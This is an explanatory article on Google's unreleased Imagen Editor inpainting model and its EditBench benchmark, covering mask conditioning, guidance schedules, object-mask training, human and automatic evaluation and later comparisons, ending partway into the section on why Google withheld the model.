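# Imagen Editor and EditBench: Google's unreleased text-guided inpainting model and its benchmark

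## What Imagen Editor is and how it makes an edit

Imagen Editor is an image-editing model that Google researchers built in 2022. The user supplies a picture, marks the part to change and describes what should go there. The model repaints that part to fit both the description and the rest of the picture. Researchers call this task text-guided inpainting. Plain inpainting fills a hole using only its surroundings, which is enough to remove a scratch or an unwanted passer-by. With a text prompt, the user can also ask for something the surroundings don't suggest.

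In one example from EditBench, the test set that the same researchers built to score such edits, the picture shows a farm field with an object in the middle. A mask, a black-and-white map that marks which pixels the model should repaint, covers the object with a loose shape that doesn't reveal what is underneath. The prompt is "a metal cat". A successful edit puts a metal cat in the masked area, sitting plausibly on the ground, and leaves the rest of the field unchanged. A wooden cat would fail, and so would a patch of empty field, even if it blended in well.

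Wang, Saharia and colleagues (2022) described the model in a preprint, *Imagen Editor and EditBench*, which they posted on 13 December 2022 and revised in April 2023. One caption calls the model "Imagenator". Wang and Montgomery (2023) gave a shorter account in a blog post of the same name on 9 June 2023. The team presented a poster that month at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, and the proceedings contain the final version of the paper (Wang, Saharia and colleagues, 2023). Google released the test set but not the model, citing responsible-AI concerns.

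The everyday use is touching up pictures, such as changing an object in a holiday photo or fixing a detail in a generated picture without starting over. The slides *Imagen Editor & EditBench*, by Wang, Saharia and colleagues, add a second use, generating training data. In a project called ROSIE, Google researchers generated varied surroundings to teach robots to move about and handle objects. Other editing methods of the time worked from the picture and the text alone. A mask makes the edit more precise because the user decides exactly where the change stops.

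### The model underneath

Imagen Editor is a modified version of Imagen, a text-to-image model that Saharia, Chan and colleagues introduced in May 2022 in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. Imagen is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. In training, the researchers add random noise to real pictures in randomly varying amounts and adjust a neural network until it can estimate the clean picture from the noisy one. To generate a new image, the sampling program starts from pure noise. The network estimates a clean picture, the program moves part of the way towards that estimate, and the cycle repeats with a little less noise each time.

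Imagen first passes the prompt through T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text, which turns it into a list of vectors. The image network receives these vectors along with the noisy picture at every step. Saharia and colleagues left T5-XXL unchanged and trained only the image networks. They found that a bigger text encoder improved the pictures more than a bigger image network did. Imagen Editor uses the same encoder, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that it helps with longer prompts.

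Imagen uses three diffusion models in sequence, called a cascade, which keeps each model fairly simple. The base model has 2 billion parameters and makes a 64×64 pixel image. A 600-million-parameter model enlarges this to 256×256, and a 400-million-parameter model enlarges that to 1024×1024. Like the base model, the two enlarging models start from noise and receive the prompt, but they also receive the smaller image as a guide.

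### Putting the picture and the mask into the model

Plain Imagen has no input for an existing picture. One way to edit a picture without retraining the model is to overwrite everything outside the mask with a suitably noised copy of the original after each denoising step, so that the model fills in only the rest. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) report that early experiments with this method, using OpenAI's text-to-image model of the same name, sometimes produced visible flaws at the edges. They attributed the flaws to the model receiving only a noisy version of the surroundings. In the first steps, when the noise is strongest, that version contains very little information about what the new content has to match.

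So Nichol and colleagues trained their model further on inpainting. They erased random regions of training pictures and gave the model the noise-free remainder along with the mask. Imagen Editor also takes this approach. Both approaches are still in use. *Self-Prompting Diffusion Transformer for Open-Vocabulary Scene Text Editing via In-Context Learning* (2026) divides diffusion inpainting into methods that only alter the sampling, methods that fine-tune a model on masks and masked images, and newer plug-in designs that avoid retraining the whole model.

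An image network takes its input as a stack of equally sized layers, called channels. A colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. GLIDE's inpainting version adds four more to the noisy image's three. Three of the added channels hold the picture to edit and one holds the mask, and all four line up pixel for pixel with the noisy image. Imagen Editor extends the stack in the same way.

Imagen Editor differs in that the picture and the mask enter every stage at 1024×1024, even the base model, which works on a 64×64 image. Layers in a stack must match in size, so the picture and the mask have to be shrunk sixteenfold in each direction for the base model and fourfold for the middle one.

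Wang and colleagues found "significant artifacts along the mask boundaries" in the finished image when they used bicubic resizing, which computes each new pixel as a fixed weighted average of nearby old pixels. They do not explain the cause, but averaging may lose the exact position of the mask's edge. At 64×64, each pixel represents a block of 256 original pixels. Where the edge crosses a block, averaging reduces that part of the mask to a single grey value. A value of 0.5 could mean that the model should repaint the left half of the block, the top half, or a diagonal slice, while the averaged colour mixes pixels to keep with blank ones. The base model then can't tell exactly where the old picture ends, and may leave a seam if it guesses wrong.

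Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed average with a strided convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the picture and takes a weighted sum at each position. With a stride, the grid jumps several pixels at a time, so the output is smaller than the input. The weights come out of training, and a convolution can produce several output layers at once. One layer could respond to vertical edges within a block and another to horizontal ones, so that more of the boundary's position survives the shrinking. The switch brought much higher fidelity, according to Wang and colleagues, who call it critical. (Their introduction mentions three such encoders, although the last stage already works at 1024×1024 and needs no shrinking. They leave the third one's job unexplained.)

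The new channels also need new weights, because the network's first operation multiplies every channel by weights and adds up the results. Random weights would feed arbitrary numbers into a network that already makes good pictures. Wang and colleagues set the new weights to zero, so at the first training step the picture and the mask contribute nothing and the model behaves exactly as Imagen does.

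Training moves the weights away from zero. It adjusts each one according to how much a small change would reduce the error, and a small change can reduce the error even when the weight is zero. The model therefore learns to use the picture and the mask gradually, without first losing what Imagen could do. Nichol and colleagues had also started the weights for their extra channels at zero, and *Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same step for a later text-to-image model, whose input grew from four channels to nine.

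### Making the prompt count

Even with all three inputs in place, the model can neglect the prompt, because the surroundings often suggest a plausible filling by themselves. Part of Google's answer was to hide whole objects during training. Another part operates while the model is generating: classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. It requires that the developers sometimes blank out the prompt in training, as Saharia and colleagues did 10% of the time for Imagen, so that one network learns to make predictions both with a prompt and without. At each denoising step the network then runs twice. The prediction with the prompt is the conditional one, the prediction without it is the unconditional one, and the sampling program exaggerates the difference between them:

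prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The number w is the guidance weight. Suppose the network predicts the brightness of one pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, giving 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At w = 1 the formula yields 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is the prediction with the prompt, so guidance is off. At w = 30 it yields 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.2. For any weight above 1, the result falls outside the range between the two predictions, although Wang and Montgomery describe the method as interpolating between them.

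A brightness of 3.2 is also more than three times the maximum of 1. Saharia and colleagues found that this overshoot makes strongly guided images look saturated and unnatural. The next denoising step starts from values outside the range of the training data, and the error can build up. Clipping every value above 1 to 1 helps, but the images are still oversaturated and lack detail. Saharia and colleagues introduced dynamic thresholding, which picks a limit s from the more extreme values in the image, clips to that limit, and divides everything by s. If s is 3.2, a pixel at 1.6 becomes 0.5, whereas plain clipping would make it 1.

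For Imagen Editor, Wang and colleagues borrowed another remedy for saturation from Imagen Video, Google's text-to-video model. In *Imagen Video*, Ho, Chan and colleagues (2022) found dynamic thresholding insufficient, so they kept the guidance weight high for a number of initial steps and then alternated between a high and a low value, such as 15 and 1. They hypothesize that the high steps keep the output tied to the text while the low steps limit saturation.

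In Imagen Editor's base model, the guidance weight oscillates between 1 and 30. Wang and colleagues chose to do this in the base model because agreement with the text matters most there. This is reasonable, since the later stages mostly add detail to a scene the base model has already laid out. A weight of 30 is high compared with the 1.35 that Saharia and colleagues used for Imagen's base model in the COCO image-quality test, although that test also rewards variety, which guidance reduces.

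The low end of the schedule is slightly ambiguous because papers define the guidance weight differently. In Imagen's formula, which is equivalent to the one above, a weight of 1 means no guidance. In Ho and Salimans's formula, which the Imagen Video paper also uses, 0 means no guidance, so a 1 in Imagen Video corresponds to a 2 here and would turn the 0.3 of the example into 0.4. Wang and colleagues cite both of those papers but print no formula of their own. Under either definition, the schedule alternates between very strong guidance and little or none.

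It is hard to say how much the oscillation helps. Ho and colleagues tested it on video using CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how close an image and a text are in the representation learned by a model called CLIP. With their original pipeline, a constant weight of 6 scored 25.19 and oscillation between 15 and 1 scored 25.02. With a version sped up throughout, the constant weight scored 25.03 and oscillation scored 25.12. These differences are small, and CLIPScore is not designed to detect saturation, which the oscillation is meant to prevent. Ho and colleagues also saw more visual artifacts when they used the technique at resolutions above 80×48. It has nonetheless stayed in use. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), a report on a video model, describes a variant that alternates the weight on an input image after the first 10 of 50 steps to reduce flicker.

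### What Google did not disclose

Wang and colleagues publish no measurements for either the learned downsampling or the guidance schedule. They justify the downsampling by citing "initial experiments" and the schedule by saying that high, oscillating weights gave the best trade-off between image quality and agreement with the text. Both claims are plausible, and the trouble at mask edges resembles what Nichol and colleagues had encountered. But without scores for the model with either part removed, readers cannot tell how much each contributes to the final edits.

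Wang and colleagues also do not disclose the training data, number of steps, batch size or computing power used for fine-tuning, or the size of the modified networks. Saharia and colleagues disclosed much more about the original Imagen. They trained it on about 460 million image-text pairs from internal datasets and about 400 million from the public LAION dataset, for 2.5 million steps with a batch size of 2,048. They used 256 of Google's TPU-v4 chips for the base model and 128 for the enlarging models.

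Those figures give an idea of the starting point, but not of how much more training it took to turn Imagen into an editor. For comparison, Kandinsky 3.0's developers trained their inpainting model for 250,000 steps and then fine-tuned it for another 50,000. Google never released Imagen Editor, so outsiders could not test it to make up for the missing information. The only design choice that Wang and colleagues isolated in a controlled comparison was which parts of the training pictures to hide.

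## Training with object masks

An inpainting model learns by restoring the hidden parts of captioned pictures. Ideally, each caption would describe exactly the hidden part. No large collection of such pairs existed in 2022, so the standard method was random masking, in which developers covered random parts of each picture with boxes and brush strokes. Wang and colleagues suspected that this teaches models to ignore the prompt.

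Suppose the caption is "a dog running on a beach" and the random box covers only sand. The model can fill the hole by looking at the surrounding sand. If the box covers the dog's hind legs, the model can infer them from the visible front half. In both cases it can restore the picture without the caption, so training does little to strengthen its use of the text. When a user later asks for a metal cat in a field, the model may ignore the request and extend the field.

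Hsiao, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *FreeCond*, estimated how often random masks miss all or part of their object in the training of Stable Diffusion's inpainting version. Stable Diffusion is an openly released text-to-image model. The training masks were not available, so they used photographs from COCO, a public dataset with labelled objects, and assumed that each mask covers a quarter of the picture. Over 80% of the masks missed the object or hid only part of it.

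Hsiao and colleagues also tested how strongly the surroundings influence this model by replacing the correct prompts for 600 masked COCO pictures with unrelated ones. The results were no closer to the new prompt (a CLIPScore of 15.57) than to a description of the original object (15.62). When they shifted the mask by 25 pixels, which exposed more of the original object, the score for the prompt fell to 15.09 and the score for the original object rose to 16.38. In one picture they masked out a motorcyclist and asked for a zebra, and the model painted a person in zebra-patterned clothing. This is good evidence that context can override the prompt in a model trained with random masks. It doesn't prove that the random masks caused this, because the test didn't include a version of the model trained with different masks.

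Low resolution may also contribute to the problem. Wang and colleagues noticed it mostly with masks that were small or covered only part of an object, and they cite an earlier model, *CogView2* (2022), as a similar case. But CogView2's developers blamed the coarse grid their model used to represent a picture, 20×20 units, in which a small patch takes up very few. They enlarged the area around the patch, filled it in and shrank it back. Imagen Editor's base model is fairly coarse too. It works at 64×64 pixels, so a mask over 6% of the picture contains only about 250 pixels. Testing whether the masks matter therefore requires keeping the resolution fixed and changing only the masks, as Wang and colleagues did.

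### How an object mask is built

Wang and colleagues trained Imagen Editor, a large diffusion model, with masks that hide whole objects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Text-Guided Neural Image Inpainting*, had already used object boxes as masks in their experiments. They reasoned that a caption can reveal details that the rest of the picture can't, such as the colour of a bird's hidden belly.

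For each training picture, the program runs SSD MobileNet v2, a small off-the-shelf network that finds objects and draws a rectangle around each. It turns the detector's top prediction into a rectangular mask. It also generates a random mask, as earlier inpainting models did, and multiplies the two masks pixel by pixel. The detector is light enough to run during training, so nobody has to prepare the masks in advance.

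In these masks 0 means hidden and 1 means visible. On a grid of 20 squares, the multiplication could look like this:

```
random mask      object box       product

1 1 1 1 1        1 1 0 0 1        1 1 0 0 1
1 1 1 1 1        1 1 0 0 1        1 1 0 0 1
0 0 0 1 1   ×    1 1 0 0 1   =    0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 1 1        1 1 1 1 1        0 0 0 1 1
```

Anything times 0 is 0, so a square is hidden in the product if either mask hides it. The product is therefore the union of the two masks. Here each mask hides 6 squares, they overlap in one, and the product hides 11. By itself, the random mask would have covered only one of the object's six squares and left the model plenty to copy from. (If 1 meant hidden, the same multiplication would keep only the overlap.)

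Wang and colleagues added object masks to random ones, but this is easy to miss. In the main text of their paper, they say only that they generate masks from the detected boxes, and Wang and Montgomery contrast these with the random masks of earlier models, so a reader could conclude that object masks replaced random ones. The multiplication and the word "union" appear only in the paper's appendix. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues also note that they used object masking on top of random boxes and strokes, uncropping (extending a picture past its edges) and flipping.

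The detector receives the picture but not the caption, so it may pick an object that the caption doesn't mention. The captions still describe the whole picture. Object masks make the caption more likely to mention what is hidden, but they don't guarantee it.

### What the object masks changed

For comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a second version of Imagen Editor with random masks only. Human raters saw one edit from each version next to a detailed prompt and chose the one that matched it better. They preferred the object-mask version in 68% of 720 judgments, three for each test image, a lead very unlikely to be due to chance. The object-mask version also had a higher CLIPScore (31.5 versus 29.6). Image quality did not seem to suffer, as an automatic quality score was slightly higher too (4.63 versus 4.56).

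Raters also judged edits one at a time. On Mask-Simple prompts, which name one object and one attribute, object masking helped with every kind of attribute. The gain was at least 22 percentage points for material, colour, shape and size, but only 14 for count. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may arise because the program adds a single box per picture. If a training picture shows six monkeys, the box may hide only one, so the model is rarely trained to paint several objects into one hole. This can't be the whole explanation, since the other models in the test also did poorly on count.

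On these short prompts, Imagen Editor trained with random masks scored 4 to 8 points below its two outside competitors, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. It beat both on the longer prompt types, where the T5-XXL text encoder may have helped. The same network trained with object masks led by 10 to 13 points on all three prompt types. So the encoder and high-resolution inputs alone did not give Google an advantage on simple requests such as "a metal cat".

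Wang and colleagues sorted the test masks by size into three equal groups: small (5.7% to 21.5% of the picture), medium (up to 36.9%) and large. Object masking helped more with small and medium masks than with large ones. This fits their account, because a small hole has the most context around it, so the model is most likely to fill it from the surroundings.

### Is it the placement or the size?

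Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to where the masks fall. But taking the union also makes the masks larger, from 6 squares to 11 in the example above. A larger hole leaves less context to copy from, wherever it is, and that alone could make the model rely more on the text. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A third version, with a randomly placed extra box the same size as the detected one, could have done so.

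Hsiao and colleagues found a hint that mask size matters. When they enlarged the user's mask in Stable Diffusion's inpainting version, without retraining the model, CLIPScore rose steadily with mask size, most of all when the prompt was unrelated to the background. The aesthetic score barely changed. However, they enlarged the masks only when using the model, and larger masks in training may not have the same effect.

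The object-mask version may also have had an advantage because its training resembled the test. Every EditBench mask covers a whole object, which is the kind of mask this version was trained on and the random-mask version mostly was not. *Inpainting-Driven Mask Optimization for Object Removal* (2024) describes a similar comparison for a network that takes no prompt. Object masks beat random masks there too, which the developers attribute to the closer match between training and test. Compared with random masks, training with object masks brought the restored pictures closer to the originals by 0.24 decibels when masks covered up to 10% of the picture, and by 1.40 decibels at 30% to 40%.

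So object masks can help even when there is no text to follow. But that network gained most on large masks and Imagen Editor gained least on them, which suggests resemblance to the test is not the main reason for Google's result. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies measured different things. Placement probably accounts for a good part of the 68%, but the published results don't show how much.

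### Matching the text to the mask

In the same month as Google, Xie, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Adobe reached the same diagnosis. In *SmartBrush* (2022), they argue that a model fills holes with background because the caption describes the whole picture while the hole contains only part of it. They changed the text as well as the masks. Their training pictures came with hand-annotated object outlines, which they blurred to varying degrees, from the exact shape to a plain box. They paired each mask with either the object's label, such as "cat", or a short machine-written caption of that region. They included captions because training on labels alone had made the model worse at handling long prompts.

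SmartBrush beat Stable Diffusion's inpainting version. With box-shaped masks on COCO, its CLIPScore was only slightly higher, at 0.252 against 0.246 (on a scale of 0 to 1). On an error measure for the realism of the filled region, where lower is better, it scored 13.22 against 18.13. Xie and colleagues conclude that random masking is not the best way to train for this task. They may well be right, but they changed the masks, the text, the training data and the training objective together, so their result is even weaker evidence than Google's about the effect of the masks alone.

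Masking objects during training can also have a drawback. *A Task is Worth One Word* (Zhuang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) argues that SmartBrush and Imagen Editor tend to fill every hole with an object. A user who wants to erase a passer-by might then get a different passer-by. The paper's own model, PowerPaint, learns two special prompts, one from object boxes with descriptions and the other from random masks without descriptions. The user chooses the first to add an object or the second to continue the background. Zhuang and colleagues could not test Imagen Editor because it was unreleased, so their criticism of it is an inference from its training method. The inference is plausible because the training program adds an object box to the mask whenever the detector finds something.

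The mismatch between masks and text was still drawing criticism in 2025, when Huang, Liu and colleagues wrote in *MTADiffusion* that earlier methods, including Imagen Editor, "do not strictly align masks and textual descriptions during training". They built a dataset of 5 million images with about five masks each. One program found and outlined the objects, and a vision-language model described each object and its style.

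Huang and colleagues also compared different kinds of training text. The detailed descriptions scored 26.36 on CLIPScore, the original whole-image captions 26.31 and bare object labels 26.23. These differences are tiny. The test may understate the benefit of detailed descriptions, because it compared the entire picture with a caption of the entire picture, so a better match inside the mask would hardly affect the score. In a separate study, 30 volunteers gave the finished MTADiffusion model 66% of their votes for matching the prompt, against 15% for the runner-up, but MTADiffusion also had other improvements.

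*FreeInpaint* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the picture draws on the words of the prompt and on the other parts. Attention was concentrated inside the mask in edits that followed the prompt, but much of it went elsewhere in edits that ignored the prompt. Gong and colleagues hypothesize that training on random masks and whole-image captions causes attention to stray outside the mask. When they adjusted the initial noise to steer attention back into the mask, the edits followed the prompt better. This supports the link between stray attention and ignoring the prompt, but they did not retrain a model on different masks, so the link to training remains a conjecture.

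In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from Google's, partly blame the same training recipe for the opposite fault, in which a model paints objects that nobody asked for. Sometimes a random mask hides a whole object that the caption doesn't mention. The model still has to restore it without help from the text, and may learn to treat certain patterns in the initial noise as a sign that an object belongs there. They also blame a weak response to guidance and leftover clues such as shadows.

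The two diagnoses are compatible. When the mask covers background, the model learns that it doesn't need the text. When the mask covers an object missing from the caption, the model learns to generate objects that the text doesn't mention. Object masking makes the first case rarer, but it could make the second more common, because it hides a whole object in almost every picture without checking the caption. Google did not report how often its captions mentioned the hidden object. Wang, Yu and colleagues say the ideal solution would be to remove the inconsistencies between masks and captions during training, but they chose to correct existing models afterwards.

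## EditBench and what the human raters found

The evidence for object masking comes from EditBench, a set of 240 pictures with masks and prompts. Wang and colleagues built it because text-guided inpainting had no carefully designed standard test. Earlier papers often showed hand-picked examples or asked raters one general question about each image. Raters' answers to a single question don't show whether a model that failed at "a metal cat" got the cat or the metal wrong.

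### How the test works

Each picture combines an attribute (material, colour, shape, size or count), a type of object (common, rare or written text) and a scene (such as indoor, outdoor or painted). Wang and colleagues chose these categories after studying a Reddit forum where people request photo edits. They then looked for pictures to fit each combination. For example, they might pick a photograph of a wooden patio to show a common object with a notable material outdoors.

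Half of EditBench's pictures come from the public datasets Visual Genome and Open Images. For the other half, the team wrote prompts, generated batches of pictures with Google's text-to-image models Imagen and Parti, and kept the best match for each prompt. Generated pictures can show things that rarely appear in photographs, such as a metal cat in a field.

The team drew the masks by hand and left a loose margin around each object. A tight outline would reveal the object's shape, so a model could paint a cat into a cat-shaped hole without using the prompt. Some masks are so large that they reach the edges of the picture, and the model has to generate most of the scene from the small part left visible.

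Each picture has three prompts, and the raters' questions depend on the type of prompt:

| Prompt type | Example | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | "A metal cat sitting in the middle of a farm field" | One: does the image match the caption? |
| Mask-Simple | "A metal cat" | Three: is there a cat, is there metal, and is the cat metal? |
| Mask-Rich | A fuller description of the metal cat, which sits with its tail curled around itself | Nine: the same three questions for each of three object-attribute pairs |

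The last Mask-Simple question tests attribute binding, which means giving a property to the right object. If the prompt is "a red cat", an image of a white cat on a red table passes the first two questions but fails the third.

In the main results, an edit counts as correct only if every answer is yes, which lowers the scores for longer prompts. Suppose a model gets any one object-attribute pair right 80% of the time, and the pairs are independent. It would score 80% on Mask-Simple prompts but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% on Mask-Rich prompts. (There are three factors rather than nine because getting a pair right, such as a metal cat, includes getting the object and the attribute right.) Scores did fall substantially on Mask-Rich prompts, although Imagen Editor got at least one of the three pairs right more than 85% of the time.

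Full prompts describe more than Mask-Simple prompts, yet models scored higher on them. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on captions of whole pictures and because the part of the picture outside the mask already matches the prompt. If the prompt mentions a farm field outside the mask, for example, the field is there whatever the model paints. The single general question used for Full prompts may also be easier to pass, so scores for the two prompt types aren't directly comparable.

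### Imagen Editor against its rivals

Wang and colleagues compared Imagen Editor with Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 2 as available on OpenAI's website in October 2022, and a random-mask version of Imagen Editor. Each model made four edits for each of the 720 prompts, or 11,520 in total. Eighteen raters in the United States judged the edits one at a time and in random order, with a red box around the edited region.

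Wang and colleagues found Imagen Editor's leads of 10 to 13 points on the three prompt types highly significant. They assumed every edit was independent, but the four edits for the same prompt may tend to succeed or fail together. Even if they always did, cutting the effective sample to a quarter, the least certain of the three leads would still be significant at the 1% level. A bigger gap in the reporting is the lack of any figure for how often two raters would have agreed. There were as many judging tasks as edits, so each edit apparently received only one rating.

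The side-by-side comparisons, which also produced the 68% for object masks, used only the Mask-Rich prompts. Raters first chose the more realistic image and then the one that matched the prompt better. They gave 2,160 ratings across the three rival models. They preferred Imagen Editor's match to the prompt in 78% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion and 77% of those with DALL-E 2. On realism the models were within 6 points of each other, so Imagen Editor's advantage was mainly in following the prompt.

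The results by category come from the Mask-Simple prompts. All models were worse at rendering text than objects. Stable Diffusion dropped the most, from 59% on common objects and 44% on rare ones to 26% on text. Imagen Editor led by 10 or 11 points in each of these categories.

Count and shape were the hardest attributes for the models as a group. Imagen Editor led by 13 to 16 points on every attribute except count, where its one-point lead over DALL-E 2 was effectively a tie. If the five attributes are equally common in the test, each has 48 pictures and 192 edits per model, so one point is about two edits.

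When models got the count wrong, they almost always painted too few objects, often leaving out more than half. Imagen Editor failed on the prompt "six monkeys", for example. It also painted an ordinary cube instead of a pentagon-shaped block, and made a supposedly tiny octopus too large for the car next to it. Models handled colour and material better, except in unusual combinations such as a silver llama. They scored higher on size than Wang and colleagues expected, possibly because the test contains only simple size comparisons.

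### How fair was the comparison?

Google built both the winning model and the test. Besides the resemblance between the test masks and its training masks, Imagen Editor had another possible advantage: some of the test pictures came from Imagen, the model underneath it. On those pictures, Imagen Editor had to repaint part of a scene in a style it already knew, and the prompt behind the scene was one that Imagen had handled well at least once. The rivals had no such advantage. Separate scores for natural and generated pictures would show how much this mattered, but the paper doesn't include them. (In their blog post, Wang and colleagues credit the generated pictures to Parti alone. That would make the concern smaller, but the paper names both models.)

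Another problem with the Stable Diffusion comparison is that the paper links to the general version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has no mask input, instead of the inpainting version. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they made the general version inpaint, and they may have linked to the wrong one. If they did use the general version, they may have restored the original image outside the mask after each denoising step.

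Later papers disagree about how much that workaround would have hurt the results. *One Stone with Two Birds* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2025) tested a version of it on EditBench, along with Stable Diffusion's inpainting version. The workaround preserved the background less well than the inpainting version but had a slightly higher CLIPScore, 28.62 against 28.00. *Token Painter* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports poor results for the same method. The 78% is therefore hard to interpret. The 77% against DALL-E 2 is better evidence because DALL-E 2 was a finished commercial product. Both figures describe the models only as they were in October 2022.

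### What automatic scores miss

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use automatic scores for everyday decisions. Wang and colleagues tested how well such scores agree with people. They sampled 10,000 pairs of edits with the same prompt, where raters had scored one edit higher than the other. CLIPScore gave the higher score to the edit that raters preferred in 68% to 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It agreed with raters most often on Mask-Simple prompts and least often on Mask-Rich ones. Agreement was also higher when the image region matched the prompt, so cropping the picture to the edited area helped for both types of mask prompt.

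Comparing the edit with the original picture worked much worse, with 53% to 59% agreement. This makes sense because a good metal cat doesn't have to look like the one in the original.

A harder test used CLIPScore to pick the best of four artificial models. Wang and colleagues built each one by taking, for every prompt, an edit from a randomly selected real model. CLIPScore identified the best one in 39% to 48% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. The low success rate is unsurprising, because the artificial models were mixtures of the same real ones and were probably very similar in quality.

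The average CLIPScores show a more basic flaw in the metric. Imagen Editor's edits averaged 31.5, while the original pictures averaged 31.0. The originals show what the prompts describe, so a reliable measure of alignment shouldn't score a model with many failed edits above them. Stable Diffusion also had a higher CLIPScore (29.7) than DALL-E 2 (29.1), although the raters rated DALL-E 2 higher on Full and Mask-Rich prompts. Wang and colleagues recommend CLIPScore for tuning a model but consider human evaluation indispensable, and their results support both positions.

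Other researchers at Google and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reused the edits to test the automatic measures. In *What You See is What You Read?*, Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023) included 3,827 image-text pairs from EditBench in a larger collection called SeeTRUE. For each measure, they calculated how often it would score a randomly chosen matching pair above a randomly chosen mismatched one. Two versions of CLIP reached 62% and 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

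Yarom and colleagues' own method, VQ², reached 73.6%. It breaks the text into questions and has a vision-language model answer them from the image, much as EditBench's raters did. A vision-language model called PaLI, which they trained specifically to judge matches, reached 77.2%. Checking details separately seems to help, but even the better of these two would misrank almost a quarter of such pairs. (According to the paper's table, only 36.9% of the EditBench pairs match, although the text assigns this figure to another dataset.)

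### How researchers used EditBench later

*EditVal* (Basu, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) criticizes EditBench for working only with editors that take a mask, leaving out spatial edits such as moving an object, and relying solely on human raters for scores. Its own benchmark covers 13 kinds of edit and needs only an image and text. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism about masks.

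The criticism about masks is accurate, and it matters more now that many editors work from written instructions alone. But EditBench was meant for inpainting, where the user has already marked the place to change. Using human raters is also a strength, because CLIPScore often disagrees with people. For example, Basu and colleagues' own test paired pictures of two objects with two captions, one of which had left and right swapped. CLIP picked the correct caption only about 56% of the time, compared with about 88% for an object detector. They therefore used the detector for automatic scoring, but only for 6 of their 13 kinds of edit.

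Inpainting researchers have continued to use EditBench's images but have largely stopped using human raters. Jiang and colleagues call EditBench one of the two most commonly used benchmarks for text-guided inpainting. They scored their method, Token Painter, with eight automatic measures. Liu and colleagues also used only automatic measures for their method, NTN-Diff, and ran no significance tests.

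NTN-Diff and Token Painter showed their clearest gains in keeping the area outside the mask unchanged, which EditBench's raters never judged separately. The differences in alignment were tiny. NTN-Diff's CLIPScore was 29.72, against 29.62 for the runner-up, and Token Painter scored 26.06, against 26.14 for a rival.

Such small margins mean little, because the scores depend heavily on the setup. Three papers from 2025 report these CLIPScores on EditBench for Stable Diffusion's inpainting version and two methods built on Stable Diffusion, PowerPaint and BrushNet:

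| Model | Gong and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 23.90 | 24.39 | 28.00 |
| PowerPaint | 25.12 | 26.05 | 27.80 |
| BrushNet | 26.45 | 26.14 | 28.87 |

PowerPaint beats Stable Diffusion's inpainting version in the first two columns but loses to it in the third. BrushNet's lead over PowerPaint ranges from 0.09 to 1.33. The first two teams used the most detailed description of the masked region and scored only that region. Liu and colleagues may have done this differently, and the versions of BrushNet also differ slightly.

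A method can also optimize directly for the score. Gong and colleagues' FreeInpaint uses CLIPScore as one of its targets while generating an image. It raised the CLIPScore of Stable Diffusion's inpainting version from 23.90 to 25.92, but a measure of human preference that it did not target rose only from 23.36 to 23.65.

To check their results, Gong and colleagues showed 59 volunteers 30 samples from EditBench and COCO. The volunteers preferred FreeInpaint 64.5% of the time, a competing method 19.3% and the unmodified model 16.2%. This is better evidence of an improvement than the CLIPScore, although choosing the best image doesn't show which details of a prompt a model got right.

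### How current editors compare

EditBench's results on text and counting are for models from 2022. Gong and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues show inpainting methods still garbling letters in 2025, but those examples come mostly from methods built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they are weak evidence about newer commercial editors.

*PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 editors, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Each of its 1,920 problems uses simple shapes and has exactly one correct result, such as a triangle recoloured to a specified shade of cyan. A program compares the editor's result with the correct image pixel by pixel, and deducts points for mistakes in the area to be changed and for changes anywhere else.

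Nano Banana 2 had the highest overall score, 17.1%, and GPT-Image-2 scored 16.3%. InstructPix2Pix, an older editor that Xu and colleagues included as a baseline, scored 0.3%. On the counting problems, Nano Banana 2 scored 16.3% and GPT-Image-2 scored 14.9%.

PaintBench tests different skills from EditBench and grades them differently, so these low numbers don't mean that current editors fail five times out of six at what EditBench measured. On PaintBench, an edit that looks perfect to a person can lose most of its points because the shade is slightly off. Its counting problems require the editor to work out a number before making an edit, whereas a prompt for six monkeys states the number. PaintBench also has no problems on rendering text. The gap between InstructPix2Pix and the newest models still shows how much editors have improved at precise edits. To find out whether the newest models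 still paint fewer objects than a prompt requests, someone would have to run them on EditBench's prompts and ask human raters the original yes-or-no questions.

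## Why Google withheld the model, and what followed

Anyone can run EditBench on an editor they can use, but nobody outside Google has had access to Imagen Editor. In their June 2023 blog post, Wang and colleagues explain the decision not to release it in one sentence, citing "concerns in relation to responsible AI". They don't name the concerns or say under what conditions Google might release the model later.

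The paper's section on societal impact describes risks in more detail, but its main text never mentions the decision to withhold the model. These risks are probably the concerns referred to in the blog post, though this is an inference.

### The risks and precautions in the paper

Wang and colleagues discuss two risks, the first of which is social bias. Language models can repeat and amplify biases in their training text, and Wang and colleagues expect the same of image models, whose training data they call "equally fraught". They don't report any measurements of bias in Imagen Editor's output.

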